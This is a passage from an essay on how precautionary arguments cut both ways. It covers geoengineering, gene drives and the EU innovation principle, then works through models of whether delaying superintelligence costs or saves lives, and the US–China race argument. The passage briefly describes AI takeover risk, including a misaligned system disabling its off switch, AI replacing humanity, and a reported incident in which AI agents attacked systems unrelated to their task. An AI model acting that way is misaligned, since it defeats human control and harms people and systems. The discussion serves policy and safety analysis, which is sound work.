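Asking for the size of each harm may lead people to treat a harm without a number as zero. Nobody can say how likely geoengineering is to cause a war, but a war could still be its worst effect. Analysts can instead give a range, or a break-even figure like the one for reactor accidents.

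### Lost wealth and lost lives

Many reversals concern money. Resilience's *Why the precautionary principle doesn’t cut both ways* argues that these fail because the temporary loss of wealth that environmental regulation may cause is not comparable to damage to the biosphere, which may kill a colossal number of people and destroy civilisation.

There is a lot of truth in this. Suppose a precaution stops all growth for ten years in an economy that would otherwise have grown by 2% a year. People end up about 18% poorer than they would have been, but no poorer than when they started. Unlike a civilisation that has collapsed, the economy can then start growing again.

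The usual reply is that poverty also causes deaths, which are as permanent as deaths from pollution. Sunstein's estimates of deaths per million dollars of regulatory cost are too disputed to prove much, but the Japanese study found a specific way that higher prices led to deaths, even in a rich country. In a poor country, a family that spends most of its income on food and fuel has little else to cut.

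The reply shows that money and lives are not separate categories, but not that every economic loss is a catastrophe. Slower growth in a rich country is smaller in scale than the collapse of civilisation and easier to recover from. A famine does not differ in these ways from an accident that would kill as many people. Anyone who says that a precaution will kill people by making them poorer should therefore show who would lose the money and what they would have to give up.

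### Judging the restraint that people have proposed

The 2018 draft on gene drives would have stopped releases but allowed laboratory work to continue. If scientists needed five more years in the laboratory anyway, a three-year halt to releases would not have delayed a cure. In that case, an opponent who multiplied three years by the annual death toll would have counted deaths that the halt would not have caused. An analyst can avoid this mistake by writing down what the restraint forbids, when it ends and how long it would delay the benefit.

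Supporters of restraint can make the same mistake in reverse when they treat a balloon flight that releases a few hundred grams of material as if it were a decision to cool the planet.

A restraint may last much longer than announced. Japan's reactors stopped for inspections, and most stayed closed for years. A temporary halt may become nearly permanent if there are no conditions for ending it, or none that anyone can meet. Analysts should base their assessment on the length they expect and explain why.

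### Counting alternatives and checking that the action would work

The harm of restraint is only the harm that people could not prevent by other means. Bed nets, drugs and vaccines prevent some of the malaria deaths that a gene drive might prevent, so those deaths do not count against a moratorium. McLaren made a similar point in complaining about the missing alternatives to geoengineering.

However, it is better to judge alternatives by what people are likely to do than by what they could do. Malaria spending is far below its target, so an analyst who assumes full funding will make a gene drive moratorium look safer than it is. Alternatives can also weaken each other. Chater and Loewenstein cite research suggesting that nudges can reduce support for stronger policies, such as a carbon tax.

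Another test is whether the proposed action would reduce the harm. The case for geoengineering research, for example, depends on whether the alternatives fail, the technology works and the research makes the difference. If each of these conditions has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. An advocate who describes only the harms of a hotter world has not argued for any of them.

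Dividing an argument into steps can also mislead, because multiplying enough probabilities makes almost any conclusion look unlikely. If failed emissions cuts would also make governments more willing to fund and use the technology, the steps are not independent, and multiplying their separate probabilities would give too low a figure. Supporters of research should not have to prove that the technology works, since the research is meant to find that out. They need to show only that the research could answer the question in time to be useful.

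### Comparing reversibility on both sides

A government can lift a moratorium on releasing gene drives, but the malaria deaths during the moratorium are permanent. People often call a moratorium reversible because a government can lift it, and a release irreversible because nobody can undo it. This compares the moratorium as a policy with the consequences of a release.

Almost everything is irreversible in some sense, though, so it helps to separate permanent losses from the loss of later choices. Japan's nuclear shutdown caused permanent losses but left the option of returning to nuclear power, which Germany's shutdown is gradually removing. Losing an option deserves extra weight if people expect to learn more, whereas permanent losses can be weighed like any other harm. Without this distinction, either side can cite a permanent loss and claim that irreversibility supports its case.

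### Accepting the same argument elsewhere

The last test is to apply the argument to a case where the speaker would dislike the conclusion. Someone who says a ban on geoengineering research is dangerous because desperate governments will break it could ask whether the same reasoning defeats a ban on biological weapons. If they think it doesn't, they must be relying on some further difference between the two cases, such as the possible benefits of geoengineering, and they should defend that difference.

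Sunstein has been on both sides of this kind of argument. He objected to strong precaution because precautions create dangers of their own, and later objected to people who warn, without evidence, that nudges will backfire. These positions are consistent, because a merely possible harm is enough to trigger the strong precautionary principle, but a claim that nudges do backfire requires evidence.

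Hirschman applies the same standard to his own side. Reformers, he writes, also like to claim that disaster will follow unless people adopt their proposal at once. He advises them to drop this argument and look for the dangers of their own proposals, though not endlessly, since nobody can foresee every risk.

Someone who fails this test may still be right about the case at hand. They have either left out a premise or misjudged one of the two cases, but the test does not show which. People can also easily turn the test into an accusation of hypocrisy, which brings the discussion back to the speaker.

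### What counts as doing nothing?

In disputes over geoengineering and gene drives, both sides appeal to precaution and accuse each other of a dangerous omission. Opponents of geoengineering take precaution to mean leaving the atmosphere alone, so they see the omission as failing to stop people who want to spray particles into it. For supporters, precaution means having a way to cool the planet ready, and the omission is failing to prepare. The two sides make more progress if each first says which outcome it most wants to avoid.

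People also tend to favour whatever they are used to. In an experiment with Californian electricity customers, about 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and about 60% of those with cheaper, less reliable service preferred to keep theirs. Only about 6% of each group chose what the other group had.

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite this experiment in *The Reversal Test* and propose a way to detect the bias. Their test applies when people think that raising some quantity, such as human intelligence, would have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. The name refers to this reversed change, not to turning a precaution around. If people think lowering the quantity would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is the best, since few possible levels are better than those on either side. If they have no good explanation,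 Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias. Legitimate explanations include the cost of changing and a risk that the losses would outweigh the gains.

Their second version, the Double Reversal Test, starts with a chemical in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain. Doctors offset the damage with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which would leave people more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add poison to the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for the treatment is strong even if nobody has been poisoned.

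"Status quo" can mean the present level of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two meanings conflict in climate policy, because the temperature rises if nobody intervenes, and keeping it at its present level may require intervention. Supporters and opponents of intervention can therefore both say that they are defending the status quo.

The simple Reversal Test is less useful for choosing between catastrophes. It suits quantities that people can adjust a little in either direction, and Bostrom and Ord say that it gives less definite answers about large changes. Opponents of geoengineering would agree that reflecting slightly less sunlight is also bad, but they can explain why they oppose reflecting more, because they fear a fight over who controls the amount. The test is also less useful for self-sustaining gene drives, because no one can turn them up or down.

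A preference for leaving things alone need not be a bias. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. On this view, a government that causes an ecological disaster does something worse than one that fails to prevent deaths from malaria. Bostrom and Ord set this distinction aside and consider only consequences. They mention evidence of omission bias, in which people prefer a harmful outcome from inaction to a less harmful one from action.

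If the distinction is sound, it affects how much weight each harm gets, but not how probable either harm is. It also does not always favour restraint. A government that declines to pay for gene-drive research is allowing harm, but one that forbids others to do it is more like someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns. The distinction therefore gives more support to a government's refusal to use a technology than to a ban on others using it.

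### Who has to prove what?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Wingspread rule makes the burden of proof depend on the status quo. A company that wants to build a reactor would have to show that the reactor is safe. Once it is running, the company can say that the government is now the one proposing a change, and should have to show that closing the reactor is safe.

Telling people to err on the side of caution does not help much in a symmetric case. Regulators often prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and the philosopher Hans Jonas advised giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones, but here both options have pessimistic forecasts, and a false alarm about one drives people towards the other.

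*Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, on the website Reducing Suffering, compares a substance that has a 90% chance of causing cancer with a possible replacement that has a 40% chance. It argues that comparing those figures is more useful than presuming both substances harmful until they are proven safe. It recommends more caution with something fundamentally new, such as molecular nanotechnology, where it considers going slowly prudent even on an ordinary expected-value calculation. That is good advice as long as going slowly is itself reasonably safe.

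The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden of proof, with those who want to regulate an activity providing some evidence that it could do serious harm, and its proponents providing information about the activity. In a symmetric case, this approach should also require those who want restraint to provide evidence about its effects. Each side then has to investigate the dangers of its own proposal, which it would otherwise have little reason to do. If the evidence is still about equal, there is a good case for whichever option leaves more choices open while research continues.

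### The European innovation principle

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Looking for real transparency* (2013) reports that in October 2013 the chief executives of twelve multinational companies wrote to European Union leaders to complain about "a simple reliance on the precautionary principle". They asked for an "innovation principle" to balance it. According to Fondazione Bassetti, they wanted officials to take full account of the effect on innovation "whenever precautionary legislation is under consideration". Encompass' *The Innovation Principle* quotes a later wording that covers all legislation. Supporters in that article present the principle as an addition to precaution rather than a replacement.

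Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018), a critical history by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, traces the innovation principle to the European Risk Forum, whose members included chemical, oil and tobacco companies. The European Commission first mentioned the principle in a 2015 document, citing only a paper by three business groups. National ministers endorsed it in May 2016. They disagreed about whether to say that it did not weaken precaution, then added a footnote recalling the precautionary principle. Goyens, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, asked the European Parliament in *Precautionary principle under attack* (2018) to remove the innovation principle from the rules for the EU's research programme.

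The innovation principle is now part of the European Commission's guidance for preparing laws. The Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* describes it as a requirement to consider innovation while upholding Europe's standards. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) examined 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025 to study how officials had applied the principle.

The involvement of tobacco companies does not make it wrong to consider innovation. As the Commission words it, the innovation principle only adds one more consequence of a law for officials to consider, which is reasonable if they consider the others as carefully. It becomes a reversal when someone uses the loss of innovation as a reason to give up precaution. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025) comes close to this. The American think tank faults the Commission's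 plans for not challenging the precautionary principle, which it says puts "hypothetical risks over tangible benefits".

That contrast applies a different threshold to each side, because the benefits of products that nobody has invented yet are also hypothetical. The claim of a general loss of innovation also lacks a stated mechanism or size, and Corporate Europe Observatory points out that it is easy to make while nobody has defined "innovation". It would be much stronger to claim that one rule would delay a particular antibiotic by two years, and to estimate how many patients would die as a result.

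Strict rules can also encourage innovation. According to a study Goyens cites, patents for alternatives to phthalates, a group of chemicals used in plastics, rose sharply around the time new laws restricted those chemicals. The timing is evidence against assuming that restrictions only suppress new products, though it does not prove that the laws caused the patents.

The European Commission's *European Innovation Act*, proposed in September 2026, is more specific about why European inventions fail. It describes projects that are too risky or fragmented to attract private investment, and firms that struggle to expand because of financial, regulatory and market constraints. If that is right, regulation is only one of several causes, and relaxing precautionary rules would recover only part of the innovation Europe is losing.

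## AI: does delay cost more lives than it saves?

Some opponents of slowing AI development argue that AI systems far more capable than people could cure most diseases and perhaps ageing, so each year of delay would let tens of millions of people die whom the technology might have saved. People who want to slow down fear that the same systems could kill everyone. Since both sides are counting lives, we can work out how much safer a delay would have to make AI to save more lives than would be lost by waiting.

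### The precautionary case for restraint

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in four steps in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

1. Many AI researchers think advanced AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but most accept that the chance is above zero.
2. The harm would be irreversible, and people might get only one chance to avoid it.
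3. The precautionary principle now covers public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment, so it applies to AI.
4. Governments must therefore regulate AI development before anyone has proved that it is dangerous.

The danger comes from two problems occurring together. Developers may fail to give a system the goals they intended (the alignment problem), and they may be unable to stop or correct it (the control problem). If people keep control, they can correct the wrong goals, and if the goals are right, losing control need not be a disaster. But a very capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to disable its off switch, since it could not reach those goals once switched off.

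As evidence, Druzin and two other law professors cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This shows that many experts find the danger plausible, but not how likely they think it is. The professors also recall that in 1991, when climate science was less certain, Vanuatu's ambassador said small island states could not wait for conclusive proof of climate change: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

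Critics of AI regulation reply that AI's certain benefits outweigh a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues answer that the "cost-effective" measures in the Rio Declaration are the cheapest ways to reduce a danger, and that choosing them does not require weighing the danger against every benefit. They also rely on Sunstein's 2005 Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which allows a large margin of safety and is an early form of his catastrophic-harm principle.

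This is a good answer to critics who worry about economic growth, because slower growth is not a catastrophe, but it does not answer those who say that restraint leaves a catastrophe in place. About 62 million people die every year, and whether a precautionary rule counts those deaths as a catastrophe can decide whether it favours waiting. Steel and Bartha's rule is to choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe. If only extinction counts, the rule favours waiting as long as waiting lowers the risk at all, however many people die in the meantime. If 62 million deaths a year also count, refusing the technology makes a catastrophe certain, so the rule favours launching it even at a high risk of extinction.

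Druzin and colleagues would also keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms, including any threat to human existence. They concede that shifting the burden of proof in this way has too little international support to be law. The requirement could also amount to a permanent ban, since researchers may never fully understand such systems. Munthe described the same endless wait for the genetically modified crop.

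### Bostrom's surgery patient

Nick Bostrom, co-author of the Reversal Test, helped draw wide attention to the dangers of AI, but he has also made the most detailed case against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Likewise, developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might kill everyone, but about 170,000 people already die every day.

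He considers only the interests of people alive today. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now living, because people who would have been born later do not count.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average person would then live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when:

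(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure is also easy to misread, because it applies only when the alternative is never building the AI. Someone who accepts that risk over never building it could still favor a delay that makes it safer, just as a patient who would accept a dangerous operation today might still prefer to wait a year for a better surgeon.

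### How long would it be worth waiting?

In Bostrom's next model, AI can be delayed. Each year of safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction, while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk falls by 10% a year, for example, a 20% risk drops to 18% after one year. The table gives the delay that maximises the average number of years people have left.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
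|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The entry of 31 years corrects a mistake in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which gives 14.3. A reader who rebuilt the model noticed the error.

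The best delay is short when the starting risk is low, since there is little danger to remove. It is also short when safety research moves very fast, because the work is soon done, and when the research makes no progress, because waiting achieves nothing. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

Bostrom then adds other assumptions one at a time. The next table shows how they change the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year.

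| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People value each later year 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| As above, and life after success is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| As above, and people are averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These delays still leave a lot of risk. Under the last set of assumptions, the best time to launch is when the chance that the AI kills everyone has fallen from 20% to about 18%, or from 50% to about 21%.

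In a further version of Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up once a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can test the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% or less after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people can also choose how fast to build the system, it is often best to build it quickly and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the rates are invented, and there would be less reason to hurry if researchers could learn as much from weaker systems.

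Safety tests make a fixed launch date less sensible, because people can launch sooner if the tests go well and wait if they don't. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### A break-even for one year's delay

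About 0.75% of people die each year. Suppose that launching AI now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that success would prevent nearly all of those deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the extinction risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

1. If the launch goes ahead now, an average of 8,000 people out of every 10,000 survive.
2. If everyone waits a year, 75 of the 10,000 die first, which leaves 9,925.
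3. For an average of 8,000 of those to survive, the chance of success must be 8,000 ÷ 9,925, or 80.6%.
4. The risk must therefore have fallen from 20% to 19.4%.

The delay saves lives overall if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. In general, the break-even reduction in risk is roughly the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance of success. The chance of success matters because a delay does no harm to people whom a failed launch would have killed anyway.

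| Risk if launched now | Cut needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.15 points | 0.2% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should oppose even a short delay unless a year of research would remove three quarters of the danger, whereas someone who puts it at 50% should support the delay if the research would remove as little as 1% of the danger. People who disagree about a pause may therefore weigh lives the same way and disagree only about the risk.

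In Bostrom's model, the break-even at a 20% risk is about 2 points, more than three times as high. The difference arises because he assumes a constant chance of dying. For people to live another 40 years on average, that chance must be 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. But most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.75% a year. The model therefore greatly overstates how many people would die during the first years of a delay.

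This greatly affects the delays in his tables. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the basic model gives a best delay of 8 months. Replacing 2.5% with 0.75% raises that to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, correcting this one input lengthens the best delay to about a decade, without counting future generations or assuming any special aversion to risk.

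### Barnett's billion deaths

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, goes further than Bostrom and wants AI development to speed up. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because "nearly a billion people" whom advanced AI might have saved would die during those ten years.

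An estimate of a billion deaths in ten years is too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in that time from all causes, including accidents and violence. Deaths will increase as the world's population ages, but they would have to average about 100 million a year to reach a billion.

Correcting the figure does not change the conclusion about either of his examples. If the risk is low, a ten-year delay must reduce it by about 7 percentage points to break even, so a reduction of one point is far too small. A one-year delay breaks even with a reduction of less than one point, so a ten-point reduction is far more than enough. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a two-year delay that reduces the risk by one or two points.

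Barnett thinks that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would do little to reduce it. He argues that aircraft, cars and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them. This is a reasonable account of those technologies, but nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone. A commenter on his essay adds that people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly, so learning from use can also be a reason to go more slowly.

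### If the benefits come slowly or the delay buys no safety

Medicines take a long time to reach patients. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, notes that researchers spent about half a century on the GLP-1 drugs now used for weight loss. He estimates that even a drug invented instantly would take at least seven years to get approved.

A fixed lag between AI's launch and its benefits does little to weaken the case against delay. If cures arrive ten years after a launch, postponing the launch by a year still postpones the cures by a year. Slow benefits help the case for delay only when something other than AI is holding them up. Suppose hospitals can run only a limited number of trials, and existing AI tools already propose enough drugs to fill them. If a year's delay in AI set cures back by only three months, the break-even at a 20% risk would fall from 0.6 to 0.15 percentage points.

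The break-even also falls if success saves fewer people. If three quarters of the people who needed the treatments couldn't afford them, it would again be about 0.15 points. It would also be lower if AI cured diseases without stopping ageing. If each person saved gained 20 years, while extinction took an average of 60 years from everyone, the break-even would be about 0.2 points.

If delay does not make AI any safer, it has no benefit to offset the deaths that occur in the meantime. At a 20% risk, each year of waiting leads to about 50 million extra expected deaths, because a launch would have had an 80% chance of preventing 62 million. This is why every entry in the top row of Bostrom's table is "launch now", although at a risk of 99% never launching is best in his model. Supporters of a pause therefore need to explain how researchers would use the time to make AI safer.

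### If future generations count

Bostrom once stressed the risk of extinction more than the harm of delay. In *Astronomical waste* (2003), he argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay wastes a vast amount of potential good. But extinction would waste all of it, so he concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

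The two papers differ mainly in whom they count. If a civilisation would otherwise last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 10 million years on average, far more than even a thousand-year delay would lose. Much smaller numbers are enough to change the answer. If all future people together counted for just ten times as much as everyone alive today, the risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay would fall from 0.6 percentage points to less than 0.06.

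Barnett rejects this reasoning for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone could build their own civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", terrible for the people alive at the time but not a loss of the whole future. He also doubts that anyone can predict how a delay would affect the world over billions of years.

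The replacement argument works only if a future run by AI would be about as good as one run by people. David Denkenberger, another commenter, points out that the two are very unlikely to be equally good, so a takeover would still affect everything that came afterwards. Barnett replies that AI may eventually take over anyway, so preventing it today may only extend human control for a while. This possibility reduces the benefit of a delay but does not eliminate it unless a later takeover is certain.

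People can care about the future without counting every possible descendant as an equal. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that counting living people's own years leaves out other things they want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes and says he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but he thinks it is worth working out what one part of a more complicated view implies.

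The reader who corrected the table also calculated how a modest concern for future people would change the wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their own expected lifespan for future people would wait 11 years, compared with 8 months for people who care only about themselves. After 11 years the risk would have fallen to about 6%, and the people making the sacrifice would still expect to live another 1,000 years on average.

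### Is failing to save people the same as killing them?

Another reply is that a pause would not kill anyone. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls delayed medical progress a "forgone benefit". A cancer patient can sue the factory that caused the disease, but not a scientist who retired a year before discovering the cure. A defender of faster development replies that a government ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation.

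The comparison with a surgeon, like the earlier one with a lifeguard, gives some reason to oppose a ban. But a surgeon normally operates on a patient who has agreed to the risk. A company that launches a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone also imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it, including those who would rather wait. If killing is worse than letting die, the deaths from a failed launch should count for more than the deaths during a delay, so a smaller cut in risk would justify waiting.

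Bostrom's simple model leaves out this distinction. He notes that the risk in the model can also represent the share of people a launch would kill. A commenter points out that the model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the plan. Bostrom replies that the simple model only measures life expectancy and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing some people may be wrong even when the totals are equal.

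### The baseline hidden in the cost of delay

People who say that delaying AI by a year would cause 62 million deaths are comparing the delay with a hypothetical future in which AI arrives on time, works safely and delivers its cures to everyone. Compared with today, the delay adds no deaths, since about as many people would die during it as died the year before. The figure describes an existing harm that might continue for longer, rather than a new one.

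The deaths still matter just as much, as malaria deaths do even though malaria is an old disease. But the hopeful baseline assumes much of what its supporters need to prove. It also lets people blame almost anyone for almost any death. By the same reasoning, every government that could have doubled its medical research budget last year has killed everyone the extra research would have saved.

People who favour restraint can make a similar mistake. If they compare a dangerous launch with a world in which humanity survives, they fail to count the people who will die this year. Bostrom is right that this baseline is not safe. But when he writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", he compares deaths spread over a century, with children and grandchildren living on, to the death of everyone at once.

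Counting all the deaths under every option avoids both mistakes. Suppose a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay leads to about 50 million extra expected deaths from ordinary causes and prevents about 82 million from extinction, so it saves about 32 million lives on average. Reporting only one of the first two totals can make the delay look either deadly or harmless.

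### Could narrower AI deliver the medicine?

The harm of a delay also depends on what people could do in the meantime. Guy Raveh, replying to Barnett, suggests speeding up specialised scientific tools while slowing down more general systems. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If narrower AI could deliver half of the life-saving benefits during a pause, the pause would delay only the other half, and the break-even would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 points.

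Barnett doubts that specialised tools would achieve much, because medical progress depends on factories, supply chains and the rest of the economy as well as on discoveries. For example, more medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because the machines also needed large plants to produce liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI agents to help far more, but thinks the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous.

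He is probably right that a protein-prediction tool cannot cure ageing by itself. But his example also shows that even very capable general AI would need time to build factories and run trials. The argument against delay assumes that a launch would soon prevent nearly all deaths, which becomes less likely the more these bottlenecks matter.

Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting more attractive. In the scenario where safety research speeds up once capable systems exist, a 50% starting risk normally justifies a pause of 1.3 years. If medical progress had already cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or about 15 for people who give more weight to the distant future. As one commenter complains, he does not estimate how likely such progress is, although it could matter as much as the speed of safety research.

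### The seven tests

| Test | How the claim that delay costs lives does |
|---|---|
| Same plausibility threshold | Passes if the threshold is modest, since extinction and near-universal cures both depend on extremely capable AI |
| Stated mechanism and size | Gives a clear size, but says little about how the cures would reach billions of people |
| The restraint people have proposed | Does well against a permanent ban and less well against a short pause |
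| Other ways to avoid the harm | Usually leaves them out |
| Whether acting would reduce the harm | Passes only if the launch is likely to succeed and most people get the treatments |
| Reversibility on both sides | Does badly, since a government can end a pause but nobody can reverse extinction |
| Same argument elsewhere | Has uncomfortable implications for medical research |

The threshold test is also a problem for the precautionary side. Some of what Druzin and colleagues write suggests that any chance of extinction above zero is enough to forbid a launch, but that standard would also forbid a delay, which carries risks of its own. It would be hard to find a stricter standard that the risk of extinction meets and the risk from delay does not, because both risks depend on similar forecasts about AI.

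In practice, the length of the delay matters most. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause. At a 20% risk, that pause would lead to about 25 million expected deaths and would break even if it cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, have instead proposed a ban with no end date. Bostrom's comparison with never launching applies directly to a permanent ban, but he notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

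Launching AI and delaying it both cause permanent losses, but only a failed launch takes away every later choice. This favours a pause if people learn something during it. However, Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

Another commenter asks what would have happened if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning. They might have risked everything for a remote chance of immortality, and humanity might not have survived. The comparison is not quite fair, since earlier generations had no technology that was at all likely to stop ageing. Medical research today is a better comparison. Anyone who thinks 62 million deaths a year justify a one-in-five risk of extinction should also want governments to spend far more on research into ageing, which could save many of the same people without endangering everyone else.

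## AI: would stopping be more dangerous than going on?

The people who would die of disease during a pause (a halt to some or all work on more capable AI systems) are already in danger, whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. Other opponents of a pause argue that it would add to the danger, because a less careful rival might build those systems first, the pause might never end, or governments might run it so badly that AI became harder to control.

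### The race argument

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to "pace" AI development, meaning slow it without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

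But he also thinks that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a sequel published that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. The point about authoritarian states is the race argument, which runs as follows:

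1. If democratic countries stop developing AI, authoritarian countries will carry on.
2. One of them, most likely China, will then build the most powerful systems first.
3. That would be a catastrophe.
4. Stopping would therefore lead to a catastrophe.

President Trump put the argument more briefly the day after the September essay appeared, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

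People often assert step 3 without showing it. Amodei warns that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but repeating that warning does not explain how the danger would arise. A government might use AI to dominate other countries or make its own rule permanent. This would require a lead so large that nobody else could catch up or defend themselves, and a few months may not be enough. The rival might also be less careful and lose control of its systems. Showing this requires evidence about how careful each side is, and getting there first does not guarantee safety. Amodei himself writes that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

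A Chinese official could make the same four-step argument with the countries swapped. There may be good reasons to fear one government more than another, but they are not part of the race argument, and if both governments accept that argument, both will race.

### How long is the American lead?

The argument also depends on whether the American lead is as long as the time safety research needs. If a year or two of research is enough, as Amodei hopes, and the lead is at least that long, the United States can slow down alone and still be first. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

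If Lifland is right, the United States would eventually lose its lead by slowing down alone, but carrying on would mean building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. So he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

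This is a better answer to the race argument than an unconditional halt, because the lead shrinks only for as long as the talks last. It is still risky, because American officials might not recognise in time that the talks had failed.

The public evidence on the US lead over China is vague. Trump says the United States is ahead, while ABC News reports that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. Neither gives a number of months, but both claims fit a short lead better than one of many years. The exact length hardly matters if Lifland is right about how long safety will take, but if Amodei is right, the difference between six months and eighteen could decide whether the United States can safely slow down alone.

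China's progress may also depend on America's. In September 2026 US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China's commerce ministry dismissed the accusation as groundless. If the agencies are right, an American pause would slow China too, which weakens step 2.

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) makes a similar argument about companies. Precautions take time and money, so a company needs a comfortable lead to take them. If the leading companies paused alone, others would catch up and take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. His argument is a good one against a pause by the leaders alone, but it does not apply to a rule that binds every company.

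### China's response to the call for a slowdown

Step 1 is a prediction about China, and China's reaction to the September essay is some evidence of whether it is right. Amodei asked for cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

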